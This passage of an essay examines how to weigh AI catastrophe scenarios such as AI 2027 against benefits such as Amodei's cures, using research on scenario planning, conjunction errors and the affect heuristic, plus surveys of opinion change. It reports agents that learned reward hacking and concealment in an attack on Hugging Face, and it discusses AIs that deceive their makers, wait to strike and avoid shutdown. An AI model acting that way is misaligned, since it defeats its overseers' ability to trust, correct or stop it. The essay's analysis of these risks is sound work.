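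The benefits need the same treatment. "Cures for most cancers by 2050" is a better entry than "huge medical progress", and it helps to note separately how likely the cures are and how much they would be worth. Expressing these estimates as numbers doesn't give them authority. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, raises this objection to published estimates of extinction risk. But a private record doesn't need authority, because the reader uses it only to see how far their views have moved and in which direction.

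### Choosing the set

People who work with only one scenario tend to favour whatever does well in it. *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) showed this in three field experiments with professionals. Experts thought better of an investment if it was useful in the scenario they had worked with, and worse of it if it was not. Someone who reads only the deadly ending of *AI 2027* will therefore tend to favour whatever would have prevented it, while someone who reads only *Machines of Loving Grace* will tend to favour whatever brings the cures sooner.

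Using a set of scenarios is a partial remedy, because one of them can still settle the decision. Managers at the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios when they were planning its strategy, but they bought a chain of more than 3,500 shops in 2001 because of just one, a deregulated global market that they called "Brave New World". People often describe this purchase as a success for the method.

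Consultants often recommend scenario planning as a cure for overconfidence, but trials give this little support. Phadnis and his colleagues found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affected managerial judgement, all with students. Two had measured confidence, and they reached opposite conclusions. The management scholar Paul Schoemaker, who ran one of them, thought scenarios countered one bias with another, because vivid detail makes an unfamiliar future seem more plausible than it should and so weakens people's excessive trust in the future they already expect. In the field experiments, however, using several scenarios neither raised nor lowered the experts' confidence overall. Lower confidence would have been an improvement only if the experts had been too confident to begin with.

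Showing people a good and a bad scenario can make their forecasts worse. In an experiment on product demand, some participants saw only past sales, while others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario. The second group forecast less accurately and made worse production decisions. They seemed to focus on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discount the other. Someone who read *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay in the week after the Hugging Face attack could easily have done the same. Such a reader should ask which scenario the latest news supports, and whether one event deserves so much weight.

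The set of scenarios should also include the baseline, which has catastrophes of its own. According to Harford, the forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5%. If the two figures refer to disasters of about the same size, a large part of the danger comes from causes other than AI. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* attributed only about two-thirds of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI. The set should therefore include a plain account of an ordinary pandemic in 2040, with no AI to help design the vaccine.

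### Why a longer list seems more dangerous

Presenting more scenarios may also distort estimates of risk. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises an article in which the AI researcher Toby Walsh discusses five ways AI might end humanity. They range from an attack that no human could foresee to a slow unravelling of society through job losses, misinformation and loneliness. Walsh offers some reassurance about most of them, but a person who has just read all five may still put the total risk higher than if asked only about "AI catastrophe".

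Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. People generally judge "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" more likely than "death from an accident", although both cover exactly the same cases. Spelling out an outcome like this is called *unpacking* it. Unpacking the alternatives to an outcome makes the outcome seem less likely.

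Doctors also give a group of possibilities a higher probability when some of them are named. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with pain in her lower abdomen. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The other half read the same case with three more diagnoses listed, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

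It is hard to say which group did better, because the longer list may have reminded some doctors of a disease they had forgotten. That explanation doesn't work for the next result. The researchers asked 52 doctors in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, later death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. Exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen, so the estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%.

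Unpacking can also affect what people decide. Among 148 medical students considering a woman with a fever and a headache, 20% recommended a brain scan when the case notes mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32% did when the notes also named several more serious conditions. Karmarkar (2022) cites similar effects on judgements about product failures, financial audits and trial verdicts.

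This distortion can favour either side of the argument about AI. Comparing five detailed catastrophes with "or things go fine" will make catastrophe look too likely. *Machines of Loving Grace* unpacks the benefits into progress on infectious disease, cancer, mental illness and poverty, so a reader who compares these with the single word "risk" will probably err in the other direction. Redelmeier and his colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and to compare possibilities described in similar detail. For AI, that means also listing the ways catastrophe might not happen. Progress might stall before superintelligence, governments might forbid it, alignment might work, or people might detect dangerous systems and switch them off. The reader should also check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100%.

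### Taking a story apart

A detailed story can mislead in the same way as a long list. In April 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 students in British Columbia to estimate the chance of a disaster in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The first group's estimate should have been at least as high, because it covered floods from any cause, including earthquakes. But the average was 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for one caused by a California earthquake.

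Professionals made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, 115 participants, most of them working analysts, considered whether the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The average estimate was 0.14%. For a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations, it was 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story more coherent but less likely to come true in full. Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*.

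Someone who hadn't considered that an earthquake could cause a great flood may have good reason to raise their estimate for such a flood after reading about one, but their estimate for a great flood from any cause must then be at least as high. Similarly, a reader who now gives a 10% chance to AI killing everyone with pathogens can't leave the chance of AI killing everyone by any means at 5%.

Tversky and Kahneman also found ways to reduce the mistake. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. In this group, 65% gave a higher figure for the second. When other students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, only 31% made the mistake. Asking for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage reduced the share to 25%, and combining the two methods reduced it to 11%. A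 reader of *AI 2027* can use both methods by estimating how many of 100 possible futures would include each step, and then how many would include all of them.

Suppose the reader breaks the deadly ending into six steps. AI takes over most AI research. This produces a superintelligence. The superintelligence has aims its makers did not intend. They fail to notice, or carry on anyway. It gets the factories and laboratories it needs. It kills nearly everyone before anyone can stop it. If each step has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is

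0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26.

Every step seems likely, yet the complete story comes true only about one time in four.

The probability of each step depends heavily on whether the earlier ones have happened. People who miss the first sign of deception will probably miss the second, and an AI that has already fooled its makers may find the remaining steps easier. If the first two steps each have an 80% chance, and the last four each have a 95% chance once those two have happened, the chance of all six is 52%, twice the 26% that results from giving every step 80%. The result also depends on how many steps the estimator chooses. Splitting one of the six into two, and giving each half 80% out of habit, lowers the answer from 26% to 21% without any new evidence.

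### The pathways left out

There is an opposite error, which sceptics are more likely to make. The 26% is the chance of one story. AI could also cause catastrophe by helping people to make a weapon, by contributing to a nuclear war, or through a gradual loss of control in which nobody fires a shot. If there were three pathways with a 26% chance each, and they were independent, the chance that at least one came about would be

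1 − (0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74) ≈ 0.60.

Real pathways overlap. If all three depended on the same first two steps, the total would be about 51%. Either way, someone who multiplies one scenario down to a small number, and concludes that AI is safe, has left out most of the danger in this example. (The percentages are invented, and the 80% is generous.)

A reader can check the total by estimating the chance that every way of avoiding catastrophe fails. If each of the four ways listed earlier, from stalled progress to switching off dangerous systems, has a 60% chance of failing given that the ones before it have failed, then the chance that all four fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 13%. This method tends to overestimate the risk because it leaves out ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Adding up known pathways tends to underestimate it, since some catastrophes are also unforeseen, so the total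 from pathways should be lower than the figure from failures. A reader who got 51% from pathways and 13% from failures would know that some of their estimates contradicted each other.

Several people are trying to do this more systematically. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents an online tree of AI dangers. Readers enter their own probabilities and see which assumptions most affect their total. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) borrow a method from nuclear power and aerospace engineering. They say current AI assessments test selectively, rest on undocumented assumptions and often make no serious attempt to cover all the pathways to harm.

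### Asking for the evidence

In 1942 physicists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that such a reaction could not release energy faster than the air would lose it, and the test went ahead three years later. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recommends the same discipline for AI, which means examining demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately. This is harder for AI because the danger the physicists studied depended on one step they had equations for, while nobody has equations for the steps in *AI 2027*, though there is evidence for some of them.

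Amodei reported in September that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. This supports the first step of the process, but doesn't establish that the process leads to superintelligence within a year or so.

The attack on Hugging Face is the obvious evidence on unintended aims. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal see little sign that the agents acted of their own volition. In training, undetected cheating had earned rewards, so the agents learned both to cheat and to cover it up. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured test environment, with its standard safeguards switched off. These test conditions are a good reason not to assume that commercial products would behave the same way. But the scenario in *AI 2027* requires training that teaches a system to do things its makers did not intend and to hide them, not volition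 in any deep sense, and the Breakthrough account describes something of that kind on a small scale.

Walsh doubts that intelligence brings power. He thinks an AI that wanted to turn the world into paper clips would need planning permission and face lawsuits and public anger long before it succeeded. This objection is fair against a machine acting alone but weaker against *AI 2027*, where governments afraid of losing a race willingly give the AI its factories. The relevant evidence there is how readily rival governments drop their own safeguards.

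The last step depends on biology. Walsh notes that viruses that spread easily tend to be less lethal, since a disease that kills quickly has less time to spread. In *AI 2027*, the pathogens do no harm until the AI triggers them, so this tendency doesn't settle whether the last step is possible. That depends on whether anyone could make such pathogens, and the story offers no evidence on that. Walsh also mentions a Stanford experiment in which an AI model designed 16 new viruses that a mail-order laboratory then made for a couple of hundred thousand dollars. The experiment demonstrates some ability to design viruses, but far less than would be needed to kill nearly everyone. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* likewise concludes that the most serious warnings about AI and biological weapons rest on limited evidence.

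Smaller disasters may determine whether anyone intervenes in time. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected such warnings to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and others did not. In *AI 2027*, the AI gives no warning because it waits until it can win. A reader who doubts that an AI would wait has reason to lower their estimate at this step, but can leave the others unchanged.

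The optimistic scenario deserves the same scrutiny. For Amodei's cures to reach patients, very capable AI has to arrive, it has to speed up research about tenfold, clinical trials have to confirm the results, regulators have to approve the treatments, and health systems have to pay for them. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is about 33%. This figure underestimates the chance of getting the cures, because weaker AI or ordinary research could also produce many of them. The calculation is still a useful correction for anyone who treats the cures as certain and the catastrophe as only possible.

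### Is extinction the wrong test?

The Breakthrough writers distrust extinction probabilities. They want people to examine the pathways to extinction, and the assumptions and mathematics behind figures that look precise. They claim no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from predictions of apocalypse. In their experience, new risks and their remedies usually turn out to be more familiar than either side admits.

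The Breakthrough writers use RAND's 2025 study of extinction scenarios to illustrate the problem. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though hundreds of millions or even billions might die. It judged extinction through geoengineering plausible because an AI might secretly produce vast amounts of extremely potent greenhouse gases. The Breakthrough writers wonder why an AI able to take over industry on that scale couldn't make more warheads.

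That criticism suggests a useful check. A reader should assume the same AI capabilities in every scenario, so if an AI can run secret gas factories in one, it should be equally capable in the others. But removing the inconsistency doesn't necessarily lower the risk. One could conclude that the gas factories are far-fetched, or that an AI capable of building them could make nuclear war deadly enough to kill everyone after all.

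The paper's main conclusion is that extinction is the wrong standard for judging the safety of AI, since a nuclear holocaust would be unthinkable even if some people survived. It is right that extinction shouldn't be the only outcome a reader records, because a reader who records nothing else will treat a war that kills two billion people as though it had gone well. Extinction can still be recorded separately, because it would also destroy everything that later generations might have had.

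### Steps that nobody can describe

Asking for evidence at every step of a scenario works less well when one step is a superintelligence coming up with an unspecified plan. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) gives three reasons, which he calls "persuasion paradoxes", why a convincing, detailed pathway to extinction is hard to produce. Nielsen is a scientist who worked on AI and became worried enough to consider leaving the field.

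First, people can discover any pathway they can describe in detail today without superhuman intelligence, so published scenarios leave out the plans that would make a superintelligence more dangerous than a clever human. Second, a strong enough argument would probably lead people to act and so prevent the disaster it described. Third, people who could write a convincing plan for causing human extinction are, sensibly, reluctant to write or share it.

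Nielsen contrasts this with the warning that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein gave President Roosevelt about atomic weapons. They could say which materials would split and explain how a chain reaction would run away. Even so, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the bomb would never go off.

These are good reasons not to take comfort from the lack of a complete pathway, but they are not evidence that one exists. If there were no pathway, we would also expect nobody to have produced one. Walsh calls the unforeseeable attack the hardest scenario to argue against, but this is partly a weakness, since no observation could count against it. Authors can likewise use the second paradox to excuse any failed prediction. Those who rely on it should state beforehand what will happen if nobody acts, so that others can tell an averted disaster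 from a false alarm.

Much of *AI 2027* does not depend on superhuman methods. People can judge whether a company under pressure would keep using a system it had caught deceiving it, or whether a government would let such a system run its factories. Where the scenario does depend on superhuman methods, the reader can give a single probability to "some method we don't know" instead of settling on the pathogens because they are easy to picture. That probability will depend heavily on the reader's background. Nielsen suspects that physicists and chemists have a feeling for how much power lies hidden in the physical world that many economists lack, but that physicists often have a poor feeling for scarcity. It would help to ask someone with the other kind of training before settling on a number.

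### Keeping risk and benefit apart

A reader who follows all of this advice about risk can still misjudge benefit. Useful technologies can be dangerous or safe, but people tend to ban dangerous ones that are useless, so across real technologies risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together. Yet people usually judge riskier technologies to be less beneficial. In 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that this pattern was connected with how much people liked the thing they were judging. People tended to rate the benefits of things they liked as high and the risks as low, and the reverse for things they disliked. This habit of judging both risk and benefit from one overall feeling is called the *affect heuristic*.

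Their result could also have arisen if people thought carefully about benefits minus risks and reported the difference whichever question they heard. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They had 54 Australian students rate 23 things, such as cars, cigarettes and chemical plants, for risk and for benefit. Some had about five seconds for each rating and others had as long as they liked. Those with less time mixed up risk and benefit more. For a typical item, the correlation between the two ratings was −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without it.

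In a second experiment, just over 200 students in Oregon read short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only about high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. A passage on the good safety record of nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage didn't mention benefits. But the passages changed the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicted 45% of the time, didn't change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

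*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Passages about high risk lowered the benefit ratings by about 1.0 point on average, and passages about low risk raised them by about 0.7. Passages about high benefit lowered the risk ratings by about 0.6, but passages about low benefit did not raise them. The researchers caution that neither their experiment nor the original showed that feelings cause the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. People may be reasoning in some other way that has the same result.

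If the same thing happens with AI, a reader of *AI 2027* will think less of the cures, even though nothing in the story is evidence against them. Cures and pathogens draw on the same knowledge of biology, so learning of the danger should *raise* the reader's estimate of what the AI could do for medicine, but the affect heuristic leads them to lower it. Amodei's essay may make the technology seem safer, though it contains little about safety. Reading the essay after the scenario won't reliably cancel the scenario's effect, because the two distortions differ in size and vary from person to person.

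The first record makes such shifts visible. Here is how it might look for an invented reader:

| Entry | Before reading | Just after *AI 2027* | After checking the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills most people by 2050 | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of cures for most cancers by 2050, if it does not | 50% | 35% | 55% |
| Worth of those cures, out of 10 | 9 | 7 | 9 |

This reader asked what had caused the change in each line. They had never considered that an AI might behave well for years to gain trust, and that new possibility justified some of the rise in the first line. The rest of the rise disappeared when they multiplied the probabilities of the steps. They found no reason for the fall in the second line, and on reflection the story made very capable medical AI seem a little more likely. Nothing in the story made a cure worth less to a patient, so they put the third line back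 to 9.

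## What happens to people's views of AI after they meet catastrophic arguments

Researchers have tried parts of that table's hypothetical exercise on real people. Some read a few headlines, and others argued with rival forecasters for months. Newcomers usually became somewhat more worried, while experts hardly changed their views. The researchers mostly asked about the first line of the table, the chance of catastrophe, so they have learned much less about the other two, the chance of the benefits and what those benefits are worth.

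### Five headlines about extinction

Critics of the AI industry often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this complaint between February and June 2024. They included 10,800 people, about 9,300 of them American and the rest British. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about existential threats, one about present harms and one about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality.

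People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than people who read nothing did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect was small, but the text was very short. The third experiment also found a difference of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance. Testing that many hypotheses will produce some positive results by chance.

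The evidence for distraction was weak. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance.

These results are limited evidence of how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. Respondents rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and a person can become convinced that AI could kill everyone without thinking that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the effects they report for those questions concern present harms, not catastrophe.

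Participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they came about, roughly the same as the impact of present harms. It is hard to believe that they would mind biased software as much as the end of humanity. A scale from 1 to 10 cannot show how much worse an unlimited harm is than a serious one, so people may give both an 8 or a 9. Finding out how people weigh catastrophe against benefits will require a different kind of question.

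Participants also rated AI's benefits, and these ratings could show whether reading about extinction makes the benefits seem smaller, as the affect heuristic would predict. The article charts the ratings for each group but does not estimate the effect, because the researchers were testing a different claim. Others could calculate the effect from the study's public data.

### An evening at Harvard

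On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard to hear the argument for catastrophic AI risk in more depth than a headline offers. The speaker was Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

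In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report an anonymous survey of the audience before and after the event. Respondents estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimate, and 6 lowered it.

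The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Heard about AI extinction arguments before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

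(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

The Harvard audience was not typical. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in the title, and their median answer was around 50% before Soares spoke. When other researchers asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, but without the assumption that companies carry on unimpeded, the median answer was 5%. Soares was also one of the Harvard survey's two authors, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with him after his talk, even anonymously. The survey had no comparison group, such as people who attended a lecture on something else.

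The numbers are also imprecise. People chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. Someone who moved from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points, because their answer would change from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The question was also conditional on nobody interfering with the companies, so it didn't measure pessimism about what will actually happen. Someone could answer 80% on leaving the hall and still be optimistic if they expected governments to step in.

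Of the 15 people with little prior knowledge, nine went up and none went down, but this doesn't show that they reasoned badly. Under the rule about expected evidence, one person's possible changes of mind must balance out over everything they might hear. These people all heard the same talk, so if it contained good arguments that were new to them, they should all have moved in the same direction.

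Before the event, people at every level of familiarity gave similar estimates. Afterwards, those who had known less tended to give higher estimates than those who had known more. Newcomers catching up with better-informed people can't explain this, because the two groups started level. Perhaps a first encounter with the argument has an extra effect that wears off, and the better-informed had already been through this. Or perhaps people who have argued about a subject for years have become too stubborn to consider a good point. A second survey three months later could have helped to decide between these explanations, since the newcomers' estimates should fall back if the first is right.

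The newcomers also became surer of their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares found that people whose estimates rose also tended to gain confidence, and they take this as further evidence that people were updating their beliefs. The finding is consistent with that explanation, but a fluent speaker can make an audience more confident whether or not he is right. Someone who had heard "a little" about a disputed subject and then spent an hour on it, mostly with an advocate of one side, might reasonably have become less sure.

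Two of the ten experts changed their answers. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have responded more to the objections, such as the idea that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. That is possible, but two answers could have gone down by chance. The experts also described themselves as experts after the talk, when their idea of how much they had known beforehand may have changed.

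### Experts who read and argued

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a larger group of experts. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 answered. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", spent up to five minutes reading one of four randomly assigned texts, and then rated the statements again.

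Three of the four texts were warnings. Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the case for worrying about alignment. Bill Joy's old essay was about dangerous technologies in general, and an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* gave a vivid account of the near future. The fourth text was an ordinary magazine article about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor very advanced AI. Readers became very slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance, and the warnings did not raise concern noticeably more than the magazine article did. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. One complained that a reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which is close to Yudkowsky's objection to fiction.

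It would be a mistake to conclude that arguments don't affect experts. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A common rule of thumb relates the size of each group, n, to the smallest difference, d, that an experiment can reliably detect:

n ≈ 16 × s² ÷ d²,

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. In Field's survey s was about 1.2 on the five-point scale. With n = 22, this makes d about 1.0, a full point. Comparing each person with their own earlier answer improves on that, perhaps to three-quarters of a point. An effect as small as the one from Hoes and Gilardi's headlines would almost certainly have escaped notice.

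Field also asked how well people knew various ideas from AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew more about such ideas were more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

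Field suggests that some experts doubt the danger more because they haven't read the safety literature than because they reject it. If so, examining the arguments would make experts more worried. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and some go on to work in it, so concern may lead to familiarity instead. The safety researchers in the sample knew the terms and worried a great deal, which strengthens the correlation whichever is the cause. Only the survey's reading experiment could have separated cause from effect, but it was too small and its texts were too short.

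The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much more time. In its 2022 persuasion tournament, 169 people spent about four months estimating the chances of various catastrophes by 2100. Some were specialists in those dangers, and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records of predicting ordinary political and economic events. They worked in teams, read one another's reasons and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. Months of discussion did little to bring the AI specialists and the superforecasters closer together. At the end, the specialists' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

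The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive version with 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. It published the results of this *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project between people who disagree, in 2024. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the matter. The best candidate was whether independent evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The participants estimated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

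However, the two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in the next thousand years, including by extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the danger would come, as in the September 2026 argument between Huang and Hubinger.

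In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did reach it that July. People who did well on the short-term questions did not hold consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term risk, so the specialists' closer forecast gives little reason to favour their view on extinction.

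### Why newcomers move and experts don't

A talk like Soares's may introduce newcomers to a possibility that experts have known about for years. If the experts already know the arguments, we can learn little about whether the arguments are good from the fact that the experts didn't change their views.

This explains the Harvard results fairly well, but not Field's experts, most of whom did not know the central ideas and still didn't move much. It also doesn't explain the tournament, where the superforecasters met a lot of new material and had months to think about it. They seem to have objected more to the general idea that a long argument about an unprecedented event should move anyone far from a low starting estimate than to any one step. People who think that way will also resist the next scenario, however detailed.

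We also can't simply ask whether people who know more are more worried, because the answer varies between groups and each group acquired its knowledge for its own reasons. Those who knew more were more worried among Field's experts, but less worried after the Harvard lecture. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that 47% of Americans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned about it, compared with 58% of those who had heard a little.

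### Polls before and after September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 reached far more people than any experiment could. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If hearing about catastrophe makes people think less of AI's benefits, polls should show a drop in their opinion of those benefits after the warnings.

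Polls show very little change in people's views of AI. The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 53% and 34% for September. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so two such polls could miss a change of up to about five points, but opinion of AI did not collapse. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. That was the highest figure since the question was first asked in March, but a three-point difference between polls of this size could easily be due to chance.

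Opinion of AI changed more before the warnings than after them. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the share of people expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, and that 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* describes a similar shift in a May survey. By September, people who already expected AI to take their jobs and harm their children's education had less optimism to lose.

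In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% of people were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A single poll can't show whether views have changed, and the share who express concern depends heavily on the question's wording. In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% rated the risk of human extinction as high (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Many people are evidently "somewhat concerned" about something they don't consider a high risk, and the two views are consistent.

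Comparing answers to different pollsters' questions is even less reliable. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast. In October, 64% said so in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Treating these figures as a trend would suggest that a month of extinction warnings had made the public less worried. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with random samples and found that offering a middle answer greatly changed how many people chose a positive one, although negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

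Most of these questions ask people to combine risks and benefits into one verdict, but a few pollsters ask about them separately. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% rated AI's risks to society as high, 25% rated its benefits as high, and 15% rated both as high. If the two ratings were independent, about 14% (0.57 × 0.25) would rate both as high, so people who saw high benefits were about as likely as everyone else to see high risks. This doesn't suggest that the public divides neatly into people who see only benefits and people who see only risks. The measure is crude, though, and people who give strong answers to every question could hide a real tendency to trade one off against the other. The risks people had in mind were mostly not catastrophic. The most common reason for a high risk rating was that AI would make people lazier or less able to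 think and connect with each other.

The October poll by ABC News also asked about risks and benefits separately, but its two lists don't match. The risks included human extinction, while the benefits that ABC News reports were easier everyday tasks, American dominance in AI, higher productivity and new jobs. Easier everyday tasks wouldn't justify a serious risk of extinction. Curing diseases might justify some risk, in the view of Amodei and many other people, but it isn't among the reported benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes closer to comparing risks and benefits of similar importance. In that survey, taken a week after Coxon resigned, most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and most also thought it could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common preference was to slow it down.

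That combination looks as if people changed which policies they support but not how much they value the benefits, though we would need an earlier survey with the same questions to know whether anything had changed. We would also need to know what people had examined. Those who followed the news in September mostly heard that some well-informed people were frightened rather than working through a scenario, so the country's exposure was more like the headline experiment than the Harvard lecture.

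### What more worried people want

People who see greater risks in AI don't always want less of it. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military uses of AI. Those who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of these uses, though the researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that some people see military AI as dangerous but necessary, because a rival may have it. The strongest predictor of support was how beneficial people thought AI was in general.

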